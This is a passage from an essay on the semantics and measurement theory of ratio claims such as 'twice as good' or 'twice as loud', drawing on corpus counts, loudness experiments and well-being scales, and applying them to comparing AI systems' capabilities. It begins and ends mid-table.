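| intelligent | 1,860 | 0.6% |
| happy | 2,880 | 0.15% |
| short | 934 | 0.03% |
| quick | 798 | 0.004% |

In 23 of the 50 pairs, both adjectives had fewer than 1,000 results with "twice", which she considered too few to compare. In 21 of the other 27, the positive adjective had a larger share than its opposite, as she expected. "Tall" and "short" are a clear example.

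But the shares are a poor guide to which adjectives have ratio scales. Age has a ratio scale and "hot", in everyday use, does not, yet the share for "old" is only slightly larger. "Smart" has about the same share as "hot", and "bad" has a larger share than "tall". "Fast" and "quick" both describe speed, but the share for "fast" is about 1,800 times as large.

The counts are also rough. Sassoon mentions non-native writers, duplicates, quotations and Google's search methods as possible sources of error. She repeated the search on another day and got nearly the same proportions (a correlation of 0.99), but that check would not catch an error that recurs in every search. Edited collections of text would be more reliable, but they contain too few examples. "Twice as good as" occurs only 8 times in the 100 million words of the British National Corpus. Some of the shares are misleading because "as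 ADJ as" has other uses. "As long as" often means "provided that", which may be why the share for "long" is only 1.4%. "Capable" was not among the adjectives she searched for.

Even perfect counts wouldn't show whether writers mean a ratio or just "a lot". "Smart" occurs with "twice" far more often than "wise" does (15,500 results against about 235), and Sassoon allows that this may be because figurative comparisons are colloquial and "smart" is the more colloquial word.

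### "Twice as good" as "much better"

Daniel Lassiter defended the figurative reading of "twice as good" in *Graded Modality* (2017). According to Soria-Ruiz, Lassiter placed "good" on an interval scale and took "twice as good" to be an exaggerated way of saying "much better". His evidence was that "You have to be exactly twice as good as Concha" sounds strange, whereas "exactly twice as tall" is fine.

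Soria-Ruiz replies that if "twice" could stand in for "much", it should combine with any adjective that has an interval scale, but he finds "Bowl A is twice as hot as bowl B" unacceptable. That judgment is doubtful. In Sassoon's counts, "twice as hot as" has the same share as "twice as smart as". Soria-Ruiz also mentions Erich Rast's example of a cook who bakes a dish "twice as hot" as the recipe said, at 200 °C instead of 100 °C. Some people who write "twice as hot" are probably comparing Celsius readings or doing physics, but the phrase is too common for the reply to depend on its being unacceptable.

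He also argues that "better, but not twice as good" makes sense, so "twice as good" must mean more than "better". That is true, but Lassiter can agree and read the phrase as "better, but not much better".

Soria-Ruiz's counts give the figurative reading some support. In the Corpus of Contemporary American English, he found "twice as good" 113 times, "ten times better" 84 times, "a thousand times better" 63 times and "a hundred times better" 38 times. "Five times better" occurred only 18 times, "twenty times" 4 times and "fifty times" 3 times. If writers were estimating real ratios, "a thousand times better" should be much rarer than "five times better". Soria-Ruiz accepts that the most common multiples may be idioms. He adds that if "ten times" is an exaggeration of "many times", then "good" still needs more than an interval scale, because "many times better" also describes a ratio. But just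 as people can say they are "dying of hunger" without believing they are dying, they can exaggerate with a ratio word without believing there is a ratio.

The figurative reading has to explain why listeners distinguish between multiples. If a critic calls one film twice as good as the book and another three times as good as the book, most listeners would conclude that the critic prefers the second film. This wouldn't follow if both phrases meant only "much better". Lassiter's view can explain the inference if larger multiples stand for larger gaps, so that "three times" exaggerates more than "twice". But on this account, if film A is twice as good as film B, and B is twice as good as film C, it doesn't follow that A is four times as good as C. Whether speakers accept that conclusion would be better evidence about the scale than whether they accept "twice".

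Read figuratively, "A is twice as capable as B" means roughly that A is much more capable than B. This isn't a ratio claim, so it can be true without a fixed zero. But it needs more than a ranking, because the same ranking fits scales that put A far above B and others that put it barely above. Soria-Ruiz therefore concludes that "much better" requires facts about how large the gaps are. If capability has only an order, "much more capable" is indeterminate too.

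### A scale with approximate ratios

Soria-Ruiz instead proposes a scale between interval and ratio. He agrees with Lassiter that "good" has an interval scale when it applies to outcomes. If drawing a spade is as good as drawing a heart and as good as drawing a diamond, it is also as good as drawing a red card. On a ratio scale that combines outcomes with "or", drawing a red card would be worth the sum of drawing a heart and drawing a diamond, and so would be better than drawing a spade.

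He argues that "good" works differently when applied to objects. Car *a* may be at least as good as car *b* and as car *c*, yet a buyer may prefer *b* and *c* together to *a*. So combining objects can increase their value, just as it can increase their length. But the buyer's preference shows only that two cars are worth more to own than one, not that they are better cars. A ratio scale would also require the value of the pair to equal the sum of the separate values, and a second car is probably worth less than the first to someone who can drive only one at a time.

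AI systems raise the same problem. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and always gives the same answers, two copies working together also solve 60. They can finish twice as many tasks in a day as one copy, but that is a ratio of daily output rather than capability. Two different models that solve 60 each might solve anywhere from 60 to 100 between them, depending on how much their successes overlap.

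Soria-Ruiz proposes a "round ratio scale" to allow "twice as good" while excluding "1.38 times as good". Every permitted change to an ordinary ratio scale multiplies all the numbers by the same factor, but on a round ratio scale the factor may vary slightly from one thing to another. How much it can vary depends on the halo of a round number, the range of values that people treat as close enough to it. If the halo of 2 runs from 1.9 to 2.1, the factors may differ by up to 0.2.

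Suppose one scale gives a film 2 and a book 1. A scale that gives them 4.1 and 2 is also admissible, because it multiplies the two scores by nearly the same factor (2.05 and 2). A scale that gives them 6 and 2 is not, because it multiplies them by 3 and 2. The ratio of the film's score to the book's can therefore be 2.05 but not 3, as Soria-Ruiz wants.

Changing the unit undoes this result. Dividing the excluded numbers by ten gives the film 0.6 and the book 0.2. The factors are now 0.3 and 0.2, which differ by only 0.1, so the scale is admissible even though the ratio is still 3. The numbers 0.1 and 0.001 are also admissible, and their ratio is 100. As written, the rule about factors doesn't limit the ratios at all.

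The ratios would still drift under repeated rescaling if the rule were repaired by requiring the factors to be within 10 percent of each other, a condition that doesn't depend on the unit. Each change can raise the film's number by 10 percent and leave the book's alone, so the ratio goes from 2 to 2.2 after one change and reaches 4.29 after eight. Ordinary scale types don't have this problem, because two permitted changes in a row are always equivalent to a single permitted change. Doubling every number and then tripling it, for example, is the same as multiplying it by six. On the repaired round scale, each set of numbers is admissible relative to the one before, but the later sets aren't admissible relative to the first. So the admissible scales depend on which scale one starts from, and nothing about films and books determines which scale that should be.

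Soria-Ruiz also keeps the requirement that a combination's number be the sum of the numbers for its parts. With rods, that requirement and the ordering together determine the scale except for its unit. If value worked like length, and two books together were exactly as good as the film, every additive scale would give the film twice the number it gives one book, so assigning them 4.1 and 2 would be inadmissible. The ratios can be approximate only if there are too few such combinations to fix them, and then it's unclear why "good" should have a ratio scale at all.

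A simpler way to get approximate ratios is to specify the set of admissible scales directly. If the film scores between 1.8 and 2.2 times as high as the book on every admissible scale, then "roughly twice as good" is determinately true and "exactly twice as good" is indeterminate. Repeated rescaling then causes no problem, because each resulting scale is either in the set or not. But some fact has to exclude the scales on which the ratio is 3, and nobody has said what that fact is for films.

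Soria-Ruiz considers three explanations of why ratios of value might be imprecise. Precise ratios may not exist, each person may have precise ratios but be able to share only approximations, or human perception may represent amounts with random error. He sets the first aside. The other two attribute the imprecision to how people know or report a ratio, and Stevens pointed out that this kind of imprecision doesn't change the type of scale. Under either explanation, "twice as good" would be hard to judge but not indeterminate.

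We may not need a special scale to explain why "2.14 times as smart" sounds odd. A listener would also object if someone who had only lifted two crates said that one was 2.14 times, or exactly twice, as heavy as the other, although weight has a ratio scale. A figure with two decimals suggests that the speaker has measured something, and no one has an instrument for smartness. So Solt's contrast may be about evidence, in which case we can infer little from it about whether "smart" has a ratio scale, an interval scale or only an order.

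### Speed, sales and test scores

Speakers do use precise multiples with evaluative adjectives when listeners can tell what has been measured. Soria-Ruiz cites a web page's claim that Apple performed "4.5 times better" than Blackberry. Differences work the same way. A swimmer who is six seconds better than another is six seconds faster, and a politician who does three points better has three more points in a poll. In his view, "better" in these sentences uses the scale of some other quantity, so he doesn't count them as evidence about goodness.

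Sassoon found the same thing with other words. People who compare short stories by their word counts may accept "This story is twice as short as that one". Many of her results for "twice as slow as" concerned software, discs and processors, whose speeds people measure. She also discusses "three aspirins sick", which measures illness by the number of tablets needed. Similarly, two o'clock is twice as late as one o'clock if the meeting was planned for noon, because the listener counts from noon.

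Adding "on this test" to a claim about capability makes a similar substitution. "A is twice as capable as B on this test" is determinately true if A solved twice as many problems and listeners take the claim to be about that count. But they have to guess which number the speaker means, since the claim could also be comparing failures. "A solved twice as many problems as B" removes that doubt and also avoids mentioning capability.

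The phrase "on this test" limits a claim to the test, whereas "on the Celsius scale" names one of several interchangeable ways to describe a temperature. A Celsius reading can be converted to any other temperature scale, but a score of 40 on one test has no known conversion to a level of capability, and no formula turns it into a score on another test.

Speakers don't always need to add the phrase. Soria-Ruiz suggests that a scale may sometimes be so prevalent that nobody has to mention it, as with the oven at 200 °C. In a team that judges every model by one benchmark, "twice as capable" may mean "twice the score". When someone repeats the sentence outside the team, new listeners have no reason to think of that benchmark, so a claim that was determinately true of a score becomes an indeterminate claim about capability.

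### Good English and real scales

Soria-Ruiz reasons that if an adjective accepts a modifier, its scale must have enough structure to represent what the modifier adds. This is a sensible way to study what speakers assume when they use a word, but those assumptions can be false. "This house is twice as haunted as the last one" is good English whether or not hauntedness comes in amounts. In his own analysis, "twice as good" presupposes a suitable scale, and a sentence that uses it has no truth value if there isn't one.

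People can also make up a scale on the spot. Bierwisch discusses comparisons across two adjectives, such as "Hans is more hard-working than he is talented". Industriousness and talent share no unit, so in his account the listener sets up an auxiliary scale to compare them. When someone says that a table is lower than it is narrow, the listener can treat the norms for height and width as zero and compare how far the table falls below each. Bierwisch marks many such sentences as slightly strained, but people understand them. A listener who hears "twice as smart" could similarly take average intelligence as zero. Another might start from the least intelligent person they know. Both would accept the sentence, but they would differ on what would make it true.

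Grammar can also rule out measurements that the quantity allows. Weight has a ratio scale, yet English speakers say "thirty kilograms heavier" and not "thirty kilograms heavy". Sassoon notes that in Hebrew, one noun for weight combines with "two kilos" but another, closer to "heaviness", does not. French speakers don't attach measurements to "grand" (tall) as English speakers do to "tall". Sassoon compares this to the difference between countable and uncountable nouns. "Furniture" is uncountable in English, while the Italian word for the same objects is countable. She concludes that once a distinction of meaning becomes part of grammar, languages can attach it to words quite arbitrarily.

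If one language's adjective for a quantity accepts measurements and another language's adjective for the same quantity rejects them, then whether a phrase sounds acceptable depends partly on the word. So we can't tell whether capability has a ratio scale from the fact that "twice as capable" sounds fine or that "2.14 times as capable" sounds odd. Whether it has one depends on facts about the systems, such as whether their abilities add when they work together, or whether some theory links capability to a quantity that does add. When A outranks B and the speaker has no particular test or other quantity in mind, "A is twice as capable as B" is grammatical and listeners understand it, but the ranking alone doesn't make it true or false.

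## Loudness and well-being: asking people to report amounts

A ranking doesn't settle whether one thing has twice as much of a property as another, but people can often report more than a ranking. Most listeners will give a number if someone asks how much louder one tone is than another. If these numbers behave like ratios, human judgment might supply a scale for properties that, unlike length, there is no obvious way to add. Psychologists have tested this idea extensively on loudness, and social scientists and philosophers have argued about a similar idea for happiness.

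### Stevens's numbers for loudness

Stevens, who classified the scale types, also developed the best-known methods for asking people to report amounts. In magnitude estimation, an experimenter plays a tone, calls its loudness 10 and then plays other tones. Listeners give each new tone a number in proportion to how loud it seems, so one that seems twice as loud gets 20. In magnitude production, listeners adjust a tone until it seems twice as loud as the first tone.

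The physical intensity of a sound has a ratio scale, but people usually state it in decibels, and every 10 decibels multiply the intensity by ten. An 80-decibel tone is therefore 10,000 times as intense as a 40-decibel one. Reported loudness grows much more slowly. The usual finding is that it doubles with about every 10 decibels, so ten times the intensity gives twice the loudness. This is a power law:

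loudness = k × intensity^0.3,

where k depends on the unit, and the exponent is 0.3 because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. The unit is the sone, defined as the loudness of a 1,000-hertz tone at 40 decibels. The same tone has a loudness of 2 sones at 50 decibels, 4 at 60 and 16 at 80.

On the sone scale, an 80-decibel tone is twice as loud as a 70-decibel one (16 sones against 8). This assumes that when listeners report that one tone is "twice" as loud as another, their sensation of it is two times as great. They might only mean that it is clearly louder, as people may when they say "twice as smart".

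### Doubling, tripling and multiplying by six

Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson’s conjecture*, explains how to test the assumption, drawing on a theory he published in 1996. The theory puts two main conditions on listeners' adjustments:

- Doubling the loudness of a tone and then tripling the result should lead to the same level as tripling first and then doubling.
- Doubling and then tripling should lead to the same level as making the tone six times as loud in a single adjustment.

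Suppose a listener asked to make a sound "twice as loud" always multiplies its loudness by 2.5, and by 4 when asked for "three times as loud." Following both instructions multiplies the loudness by 10 in either order, so the listener meets the first condition even though neither factor matches the number in the instruction. Narens proved that if order never matters, and some more technical conditions hold, there is a ratio scale on which each instruction multiplies loudness by a constant. The listener meets the second condition, which concerns the number words themselves, only if "six times as loud" also means multiplying by 10.

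Wolfgang Ellermeier and Günther Faulhammer tested both conditions in an experiment published in 2000. Ten listeners, including the two experimenters, heard half-second tones through headphones. They adjusted one tone until it seemed two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as another. On other trials they tripled a level they had reached by doubling, or doubled one they had reached by tripling. They made each kind of adjustment 15 times from each of two starting levels, which were 40 and 55 decibels for most listeners.

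The order of doubling and tripling made no detectable difference in 17 of 19 tests, but the second condition failed in 16 of those 17. One typical listener, starting at 40 decibels, reached 86.5 by doubling and then tripling the loudness, 86.9 by tripling and then doubling it, and only 81.9 when asked for six times the loudness. On the sone scale, a tone six times as loud as a 40-decibel tone is at about 66 decibels, so this listener was also far from the average that defines the sone.

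Averaged across seven listeners, the two-step settings were about 5 decibels above the settings for "six times" and 3.5 to 4 decibels above those for "seven times". A small bias in each adjustment might have built up over the two steps, so the experimenters asked two of the listeners to match the first tone and then make the result six times as loud, but the discrepancy remained.

According to Narens, Karin Zimmer got the same pattern in 2005 by asking for tones one-half, one-third and one-sixth as loud. Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021), in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*, cite similar results for pitch and duration. In their own experiment, 20 people compared sound with light. For example, they would make a noise three times as loud as a grey square was bright, then a square twice as bright as that noise was loud. Order mattered in 7 of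 40 tests, when chance alone would produce about 4. The second condition failed in 17 of 40.

These later results are less clear than those from 2000. Noisy data can pass a test because the test can't detect a difference. The data made order more than three times as likely to be irrelevant as to matter in only 8 of the 40 tests. For half the participants, the data favoured the second condition whichever sense they started from. The typical error also changed direction, since "six times" now tended to produce a higher level than doubling and tripling did. So no single correction would convert "six times" into the right multiple for every person and task.

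Even if a listener met both conditions perfectly, their settings wouldn't determine what "twice" means. If "twice" multiplied the sensation by 4, "three times" by 9 and "six times" by 36, both conditions would still hold, because 4 × 9 = 36. We can get this result by starting with a scale on which "twice" means multiplying by 2, "three times" means multiplying by 3 and so on, then squaring every loudness. The listener's settings stay the same. Choosing between the two scales is like choosing between laying rods end to end and laying them at right angles. For loudness, the main reason to prefer the unsquared scale is that the words keep their literal meanings on it.

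### Ratios or differences

The results on order are also compatible with addition. If "twice" adds one fixed amount to a sensation and "three times" adds a larger one, applying them in either order gives the same result, and the two amounts together needn't equal the amount that "six times" adds.

Researchers have faced this choice since the 1870s. Narens describes an experiment by the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau, who asked eight artists to paint a grey midway between black and white. The artists worked in different light, but their greys were almost identical. Changing the illumination doesn't affect the ratio of the light from a grey disc to that from a white one. Plateau concluded that equal ratios of light produce equal ratios of sensation, which implies a power law. But the greys would also match if equal ratios of light produced equal differences of sensation, which implies the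 logarithmic law that Gustav Fechner favoured. Plateau admitted in a footnote that he assumed ratios because they seemed the more rational choice.

Many people don't seem to distinguish ratios of loudness from differences in loudness. In 1954 Wendell Garner asked 18 listeners to set a tone between two others, once so that the differences in loudness were equal and once so that the ratios were. If the outer tones had loudnesses of 1 and 9, the middle one should be 5 for equal differences and 3 for equal ratios. Thirteen of the listeners chose the same level both times. Warren Torgerson concluded in 1961 that people perceive only one quantitative relation between two stimuli, and that calling it a ratio or a difference is a "decision, not a discovery".

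Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, used a test based on how people rank pairs. The numbers 7 and 5 are further apart than 2 and 1, but their ratio is smaller. People who can judge both ratios and differences should therefore rank some pairs differently when asked for ratios than when asked for differences. Twenty-three students compared the likeableness of people described by single adjectives, which ranged from "cruel" to "sincere" and included "capable". Their "ratio" and "difference" judgments put the pairs in nearly the same order. Rose and Birnbaum (1975), in *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, got nearly identical responses to the two instructions even for numerals, which do have ratios.

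We can see why one such order fits two incompatible scales by giving three tones the values 3, 2 and 0 and comparing them by subtraction. Raising 2 or 3 to the power of each value gives new scales, on which we compare the tones by division:

| | Original values | 2 to the power of the value | 3 to the power of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud tone | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| Medium tone | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Soft tone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
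| Loud compared with soft | difference 3 | ratio 8 | ratio 27 |
| Medium compared with soft | difference 2 | ratio 4 | ratio 9 |
| Loud compared with medium | difference 1 | ratio 2 | ratio 3 |

The pairs are in the same order in all three columns. The loud tone is twice as loud as the medium one in the second column and three times as loud in the third. Any other number above 1 could also be the base. Thomson's two temperature scales were related in the same way: equal differences on one corresponded to equal ratios on the other.

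Averages of people's answers can still look precise. A textbook chapter, *Psychological Scaling with “Ratios” and “Differences”*, reports that people judged physicians to be 4.78 times as prestigious as factory workers and 2.03 times as prestigious as college professors. The judgments followed the pattern that real ratios would produce. But the chapter argues that people made the same comparison whether they were asked for ratios or differences, and that they were subtracting both times.

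Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues used additional questions to choose between the scales. Hagerty and Birnbaum describe an earlier study of "easterliness", in which people judged the ratio of Philadelphia's easterliness to Denver's. Easterliness has no natural zero, so the question has no correct answer. People answered it anyway, and a ratio model fitted their answers well. But the map of cities it implied was distorted, and the distortion changed when people judged "westerliness" instead. Treating the answers as judgments of difference rather than ratio gave the same map for both directions, and that map resembled the real one.

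Hagerty and Birnbaum also asked their students to compare two gaps in likeableness, and in these comparisons the students distinguished ratios from differences. A single set of values could explain all six tasks if students compared two people by subtraction, whether asked for a ratio or a difference, but could judge one gap to be a multiple of another. This supports an interval scale of likeableness, on which "twice as likeable" is indeterminate.

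Narens interprets the similarity between ratio and difference judgments differently. He proves that if both kinds of adjustment belong to a common ratio scale, both must multiply loudness by a constant, so the order of the adjustments shouldn't matter. In a 2003 experiment that he reports, it didn't matter for four of six listeners. Ellermeier and colleagues rightly conclude that such results don't show that people judge differences rather than ratios. The results don't show the reverse either, because taking logarithms turns both kinds of multiplication into addition. Birnbaum's questions about gaps are better evidence, at least for likeableness.

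The evidence for a single operation is mixed. Five of Garner's 18 listeners gave different answers. In *Judgments of differences and ratios of subjective heaviness*, Masin and Brancaccio (2017) found that the pattern of heaviness judgments depended on whether people lifted the weights with one hand or both.

For now, "an 80-decibel tone is twice as loud as a 70-decibel one" is determinately true of loudness in sones, a scale that summarises the numbers listeners report on average, but indeterminate as a claim about the strength of the sensations. Hearing offers a possible concatenation, because an experimenter can play a sound to the left ear, the right ear or both. If loudness added across the ears, playing a tone to both would be like laying two rods end to end. Experimenters would have to establish this by comparing sounds, not by asking listeners how many times louder one sound is than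 another.

### Whether the steps on a happiness scale are equal

Surveys of well-being often ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and researchers then average the answers. Averaging treats the scale as linear, meaning that each step stands for the same amount of well-being. Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, argues that we aren't justified in believing this without evidence. An ordinal reading, which uses only the order of the answers, needs weaker assumptions. People seem to report other sensations, such as loudness, on scales closer to logarithmic than linear. The range from slight discomfort to agony is so wide that they may compress it in the same way.

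Finally, he argues that researchers believe in linearity because numerals are evenly spaced, and we tend to assume that whatever they represent is evenly spaced too. We would assume this even if it were false, so the number of people who believe it is no evidence for it.

Wodak applies this to a thought experiment by the philosopher Roger Crisp. In one outcome, two equally large groups each have a well-being of 50, and in the other they have 10 and 90. The totals are equal, so a preference for the first outcome seems to show that equality matters in itself. But readers may imagine levels that don't match the numbers. On a curve Wodak draws, "50" stands for 65 units of actual well-being, "10" for 5 and "90" for 83.75. The equal outcome then has 130 units against 88.75, so even someone who cared only about the total would prefer it.

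Larroulet Philippi (2023), in *Well-Being Measurements and the Linearity Assumption*, accepts that we lack justification for believing the scales are linear, but he disputes the comparison with loudness. Experiments on loudness relate people's reports to physical intensity, while a happiness scale relates their reports to their feelings. If reported loudness grows with the logarithm of intensity, the compression could happen in hearing, in reporting or in both, and only compression in reporting would apply to happiness reports too. He adds that some of the research Wodak cites found logarithmic reporting with about 50 possible answers but linear reporting with fewer than ten, and most happiness scales have eleven or fewer. Crisp was stipulating levels of well-being itself, so the faults of survey scales don't affect his example.

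There is also a positive argument that people read these scales linearly. Respondents want researchers to understand them, and the philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation generally cooperate to be understood. The survey doesn't define a step, so each respondent has to guess how others will use the scale. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can often coordinate without communicating by choosing the most obvious option. He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. For a scale from 0 to 10, the obvious option may be equal steps between the worst and best that people actually experience. Respondents couldn't expect strangers to pick the same logarithmic scale, because there are endlessly many.

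This argument makes linear reporting plausible, but it only describes what respondents try to do. Ellermeier and Faulhammer's listeners were presumably cooperating too, yet when asked to make a tone six times as loud, they set it quieter than when they doubled and then tripled its loudness. The argument also assumes that happiness has equal steps for respondents to report. Even if it succeeds, it gives an interval scale with an unknown zero, so a person at 8 needn't be twice as satisfied as one at 4.

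### When averages survive unequal steps

Averages can still be informative on a scale that isn't linear. Consider a survey with three answers: "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Let d₁ be the step from the lowest answer to the middle one, and d₂ the step from the middle to the highest. The gap between two groups' averages is then

d₁ × (difference in the share above the lowest answer) + d₂ × (difference in the share giving the highest answer).

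Suppose 10 percent of group X are not too happy, 40 percent are pretty happy and 50 percent are very happy, while the figures for group Y are 5, 65 and 30 percent. X is 5 percentage points behind Y in the share above the lowest answer but 20 points ahead in the share giving the highest. If d₁ is the step from the lowest answer to the middle one and d₂ is the step from the middle to the highest, X's average minus Y's is 0.20 × d₂ − 0.05 × d₁. X therefore has the higher average unless d₁ is at least four times d₂. If X had been ahead on both shares, it would have had the higher average on every scale that preserves the order of the answers.

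Larroulet Philippi gives real cases of this kind. In Richard Easterlin's 1974 comparison of income groups, which used a three-point happiness scale, the richest group is happier on average than the second richest unless the first step is at least eight times as large as the second. A comparison of life satisfaction in Denmark and the United Kingdom would be overturned only if the first three steps were 86 times as large as the last seven. These calculations concern only step size. Even with equal steps, the comparison could fail if Danes gave higher numbers than Britons for the same level of satisfaction.

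The same reasoning applies to totals. In Daniel Kahneman's research on colonoscopies, patients rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10. One patient had a peak of 8 and a total of 68.1, and another had a peak of 9 and a total of 27.2. Kahneman found that patients with higher peaks remembered the procedure as worse even when their total pain was lower. Wodak objects that comparing totals assumes the steps between ratings are equal. Larroulet Philippi replies that if the step from 8 to 9 were ten times as large as the others, the second total would rise only to 36.2. A logarithmic scale would reverse the order, but only because its top step is thousands of times as large as its middle steps.

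The ratio between the totals depends much more on the choice of scale. With equal steps, the first patient had 2.5 times as much pain in total as the second. With the larger top step, the first patient had 1.9 times as much. So "more pain in total" can be determinately true across a wide range of admissible scales while "2.5 times as much" is indeterminate, even though the scale has a natural zero at no pain.

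### What a sum of well-being requires

*The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel, 2023) sets out what a ratio scale for well-being would require. If we can compare different people's well-being on the same interval scale, we can define the average as the level at which the differences above and below it cancel out. But we can't multiply that average by the number of people to get a total, because the zero of an interval scale is arbitrary.

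Philosophers have proposed several levels as the zero, including the value of never existing and the value of a life that makes the world neither better nor worse. Nebel objects that calling a level zero gives ratios only of distances from that level. We would also need a reason to think that a life at that level contains no well-being.

Nebel looks for that reason in concatenation, which gives length both its zero and its ratios. Possible ways to combine well-being include joining periods within one life and joining whole lives, in sequence or side by side. Each has controversial consequences. If the well-being of successive periods adds like the lengths of rods, a life that goes from misery to joy is as good as one that contains the same periods in reverse. Enough repetitions of a barely pleasant day would also be better than any finite life, however wonderful. These consequences are consistent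 with some theories of well-being but not others. Nebel leaves open whether well-being has sums.

People's reports can't settle the question by themselves. In *Ethics without numbers* (2023), Nebel discusses a difficulty raised by the economist Amartya Sen. If every number for well-being doubles, everyone might be twice as well off, or the unit might be half as large, and the numbers are the same in both cases. If well-being has a ratio scale, there is a fact about which of these happened. "Ann is twice as well off as Bob" is determinate if one of Nebel's ways of combining lives is correct, but survey answers alone leave it indeterminate.

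### Ratio judgments of intelligence

Suppose a panel works with three AI systems for a month and agrees that A is twice as intelligent as B, and B is three times as intelligent as C. A quick check is to ask the members to compare A with C. If they say "ten times" instead of "six times", we can't take their number words literally. Narens's full test would be hard to run, because nobody can adjust a system until it seems twice as intelligent. Judges might instead choose from a long series of systems that differ only slightly.

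Answers of 2, 3 and 6 would show that the panel's members share a sense of intelligence more detailed than a ranking. But the squares of those numbers, 4, 9 and 36, are just as consistent, since 4 × 9 = 36, and taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences. A more useful question would be how many times as large the gap between A and B is as the gap between B and C. Consistent answers to many such questions would be evidence for an interval scale of perceived intelligence, as they were for likeableness.

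Perceived intelligence may also differ from intelligence. Loudness is how strong a sound seems, so listeners have no further property to misjudge. Intelligence includes what a system could do on problems the panel never gave it, and a fluent writer can seem more intelligent than it is. The study of easterliness also shows that people can give orderly ratio judgments about a property that has no ratios. So it can be determinately true that the panel's average estimate was that A is twice as intelligent as B, even though it is indeterminate whether A is twice as intelligent as B.

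Such judgments could still help researchers look for a scale, as people's sense of hot and cold did before thermometers. If an instrument ranked a warm bath above boiling water, people could tell that it wasn't measuring temperature.

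## Several abilities with no agreed weights: vagueness in ratio claims

Speed at a task has a ratio scale. If system A finishes a batch of coding tasks in one hour and system B takes three, A is three times as fast, whatever the unit of time. Suppose A is also 1.2 times as fast as B at writing tasks, their work is equally good, and nothing else about them matters. How much better A is overall still depends on how much weight coding gets relative to writing, and there are no agreed weights.

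### Combining two speeds

One way to combine the speeds is a weighted geometric mean. If coding has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and writing has the remaining 1 − w, A's overall ratio to B is

3^w × 1.2^(1 − w).

With all the weight on writing, the ratio is 1.2. With equal weights it is about 1.90, and with all the weight on coding it is 3. It reaches 2 when w, the weight on coding, is log(2/1.2) / log(3/1.2), or about 0.56.

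As in degree semantics, "twice as good" here means at least twice as good. We can apply the working test for determinacy to weights instead of scales. "A is better than B" is determinately true, because the ratio is above 1 at every weight. "A is four times as good as B" is determinately false, because the ratio never exceeds 3. "A is twice as good as B" is indeterminate, because it is true if coding has a weight of at least 0.56 and false otherwise.

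People can settle more than this without agreeing on an exact weight. If everyone accepts that coding's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, the ratio is between 1.58 and 2.28, and "one and a half times as good" becomes determinately true. If everyone accepts a weight of at least 0.6, "twice as good" also becomes determinately true.

If we take a plain average of the two speeds, the ratio between the systems depends on the units. Suppose B codes 10 functions an hour and writes 100 words a minute, while A codes 30 and writes 120. The averages are 55 and 75, which makes A 1.36 times as good. If we report writing speed in thousands of words an hour, B's 100 becomes 6 and A's 120 becomes 7.2. The averages are now 8 and 18.6, which makes A 2.3 times as good. The plain average gives one unit of coding speed the same weight as one unit of writing speed, so changing a unit changes the relative weight of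 the two abilities. With a geometric mean, changing a unit multiplies both systems' results by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio.

Averaging the ratios 3 and 1.2 to get 2.1 avoids the problem with units, but the result depends on which system is the baseline. B is 1/3 as fast as A at coding and 1/1.2 as fast at writing. Those ratios average 0.58, which implies that A is only 1.7 times as good as B.

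Rules other than the geometric mean are also consistent. We could compare how long the systems take to finish a fixed job, or add up the value of their output after setting a price for each kind of work.

| Rule | What coding's weight means | Ratio at equal weights | Weight at which the ratio reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted geometric mean | the exponent w | 1.90 | 0.56 |
| Time to finish a fixed job | coding's share of the time B would take | 1.71 | 0.67 |
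| Value of output per hour | coding's share of the value of B's output | 2.10 | 0.44 |

Under each of the three rules the ratio ranges from 1.2 to 3, so the verdicts on "better", "twice as good" and "four times as good" don't depend on which rule we choose. The fixed job is often the most useful in practice because its ratio compares times, which people can measure. If a job would take B an hour of coding and an hour of writing, and would take A 20 minutes of coding and 50 minutes of writing, then "A does this job 1.7 times as fast as B" is determinately true.

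### Adjectives with many dimensions

Linguists call adjectives such as "healthy", "clever" and "good" multidimensional because whether they apply depends on several properties. But a property can have several dimensions and still have definite ratios. Solt (2018), in *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales*, contrasts "full" with "dirty". A tank's fullness is the volume of its contents divided by its capacity, and everyone uses that formula, so a tank at 80 percent is twice as full as one at 40 percent. To measure how dirty a shirt is, we could multiply the amount of each kind of dirt by a weight, add up the results and divide by the shirt's size, but no one has agreed on the weights. Solt thinks "it depends" is the right answer to whether a shirt with a grass stain on the sleeve is dirtier than one that is slightly dingy all over.

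Instead of weighting dimensions, one can generalise over them or count them. According to Sassoon, in *The type of adjectives*, "John is healthy" means he is healthy in every relevant respect, and "John is sick" means he is sick in some respect. "Healthier" can mean healthier in all or most respects, or healthy in more respects. If "better" means better in every respect, "A is better than B" is true without any weights, since A is faster than B at both tasks.

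Counting the respects in which each system is good gives a ratio, but that ratio depends on how someone divides up the respects. If one system is good in four respects and another in two, the first is good in twice as many. Splitting coding into debugging, testing and translation between programming languages would triple its influence on the count, so choosing how to divide the respects is another way of choosing weights.

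People talk about "good" as if it had respects. Solt's 2015 talk *Multidimensionality, subjectivity and scales*, which preceded the paper, described a pilot study in which about two dozen people rated phrases from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7. On average, they rated "healthy in every respect" 1.58, "good in every respect" 2.54 and "tall in every respect" 4.25.

### Solt's disagreement experiment

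If the weights are not settled, two people who know all the facts might disagree about which of two things is better without either being wrong. Philosophers and linguists call this faultless disagreement. Solt tested 35 adjectives with 91 native English speakers, recruited online, to see which comparatives allow it. Each participant read 8 to 12 test dialogues, mixed with 12 others about clear matters of fact or opinion. In one test dialogue, a speaker says that John is taller than Fred, and another replies that Fred is the taller one. Participants said whether one of the speakers had to be wrong or the question was just a matter of opinion.

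The adjectives fell into three groups. The table also gives Solt's own judgments, which were not part of the experiment, about how each group combines with multiples.

| Group | Examples | Participants' answers | "Twice as …" | "2.3 times as …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | tall, old, expensive | almost always that only one speaker can be right | acceptable | acceptable |
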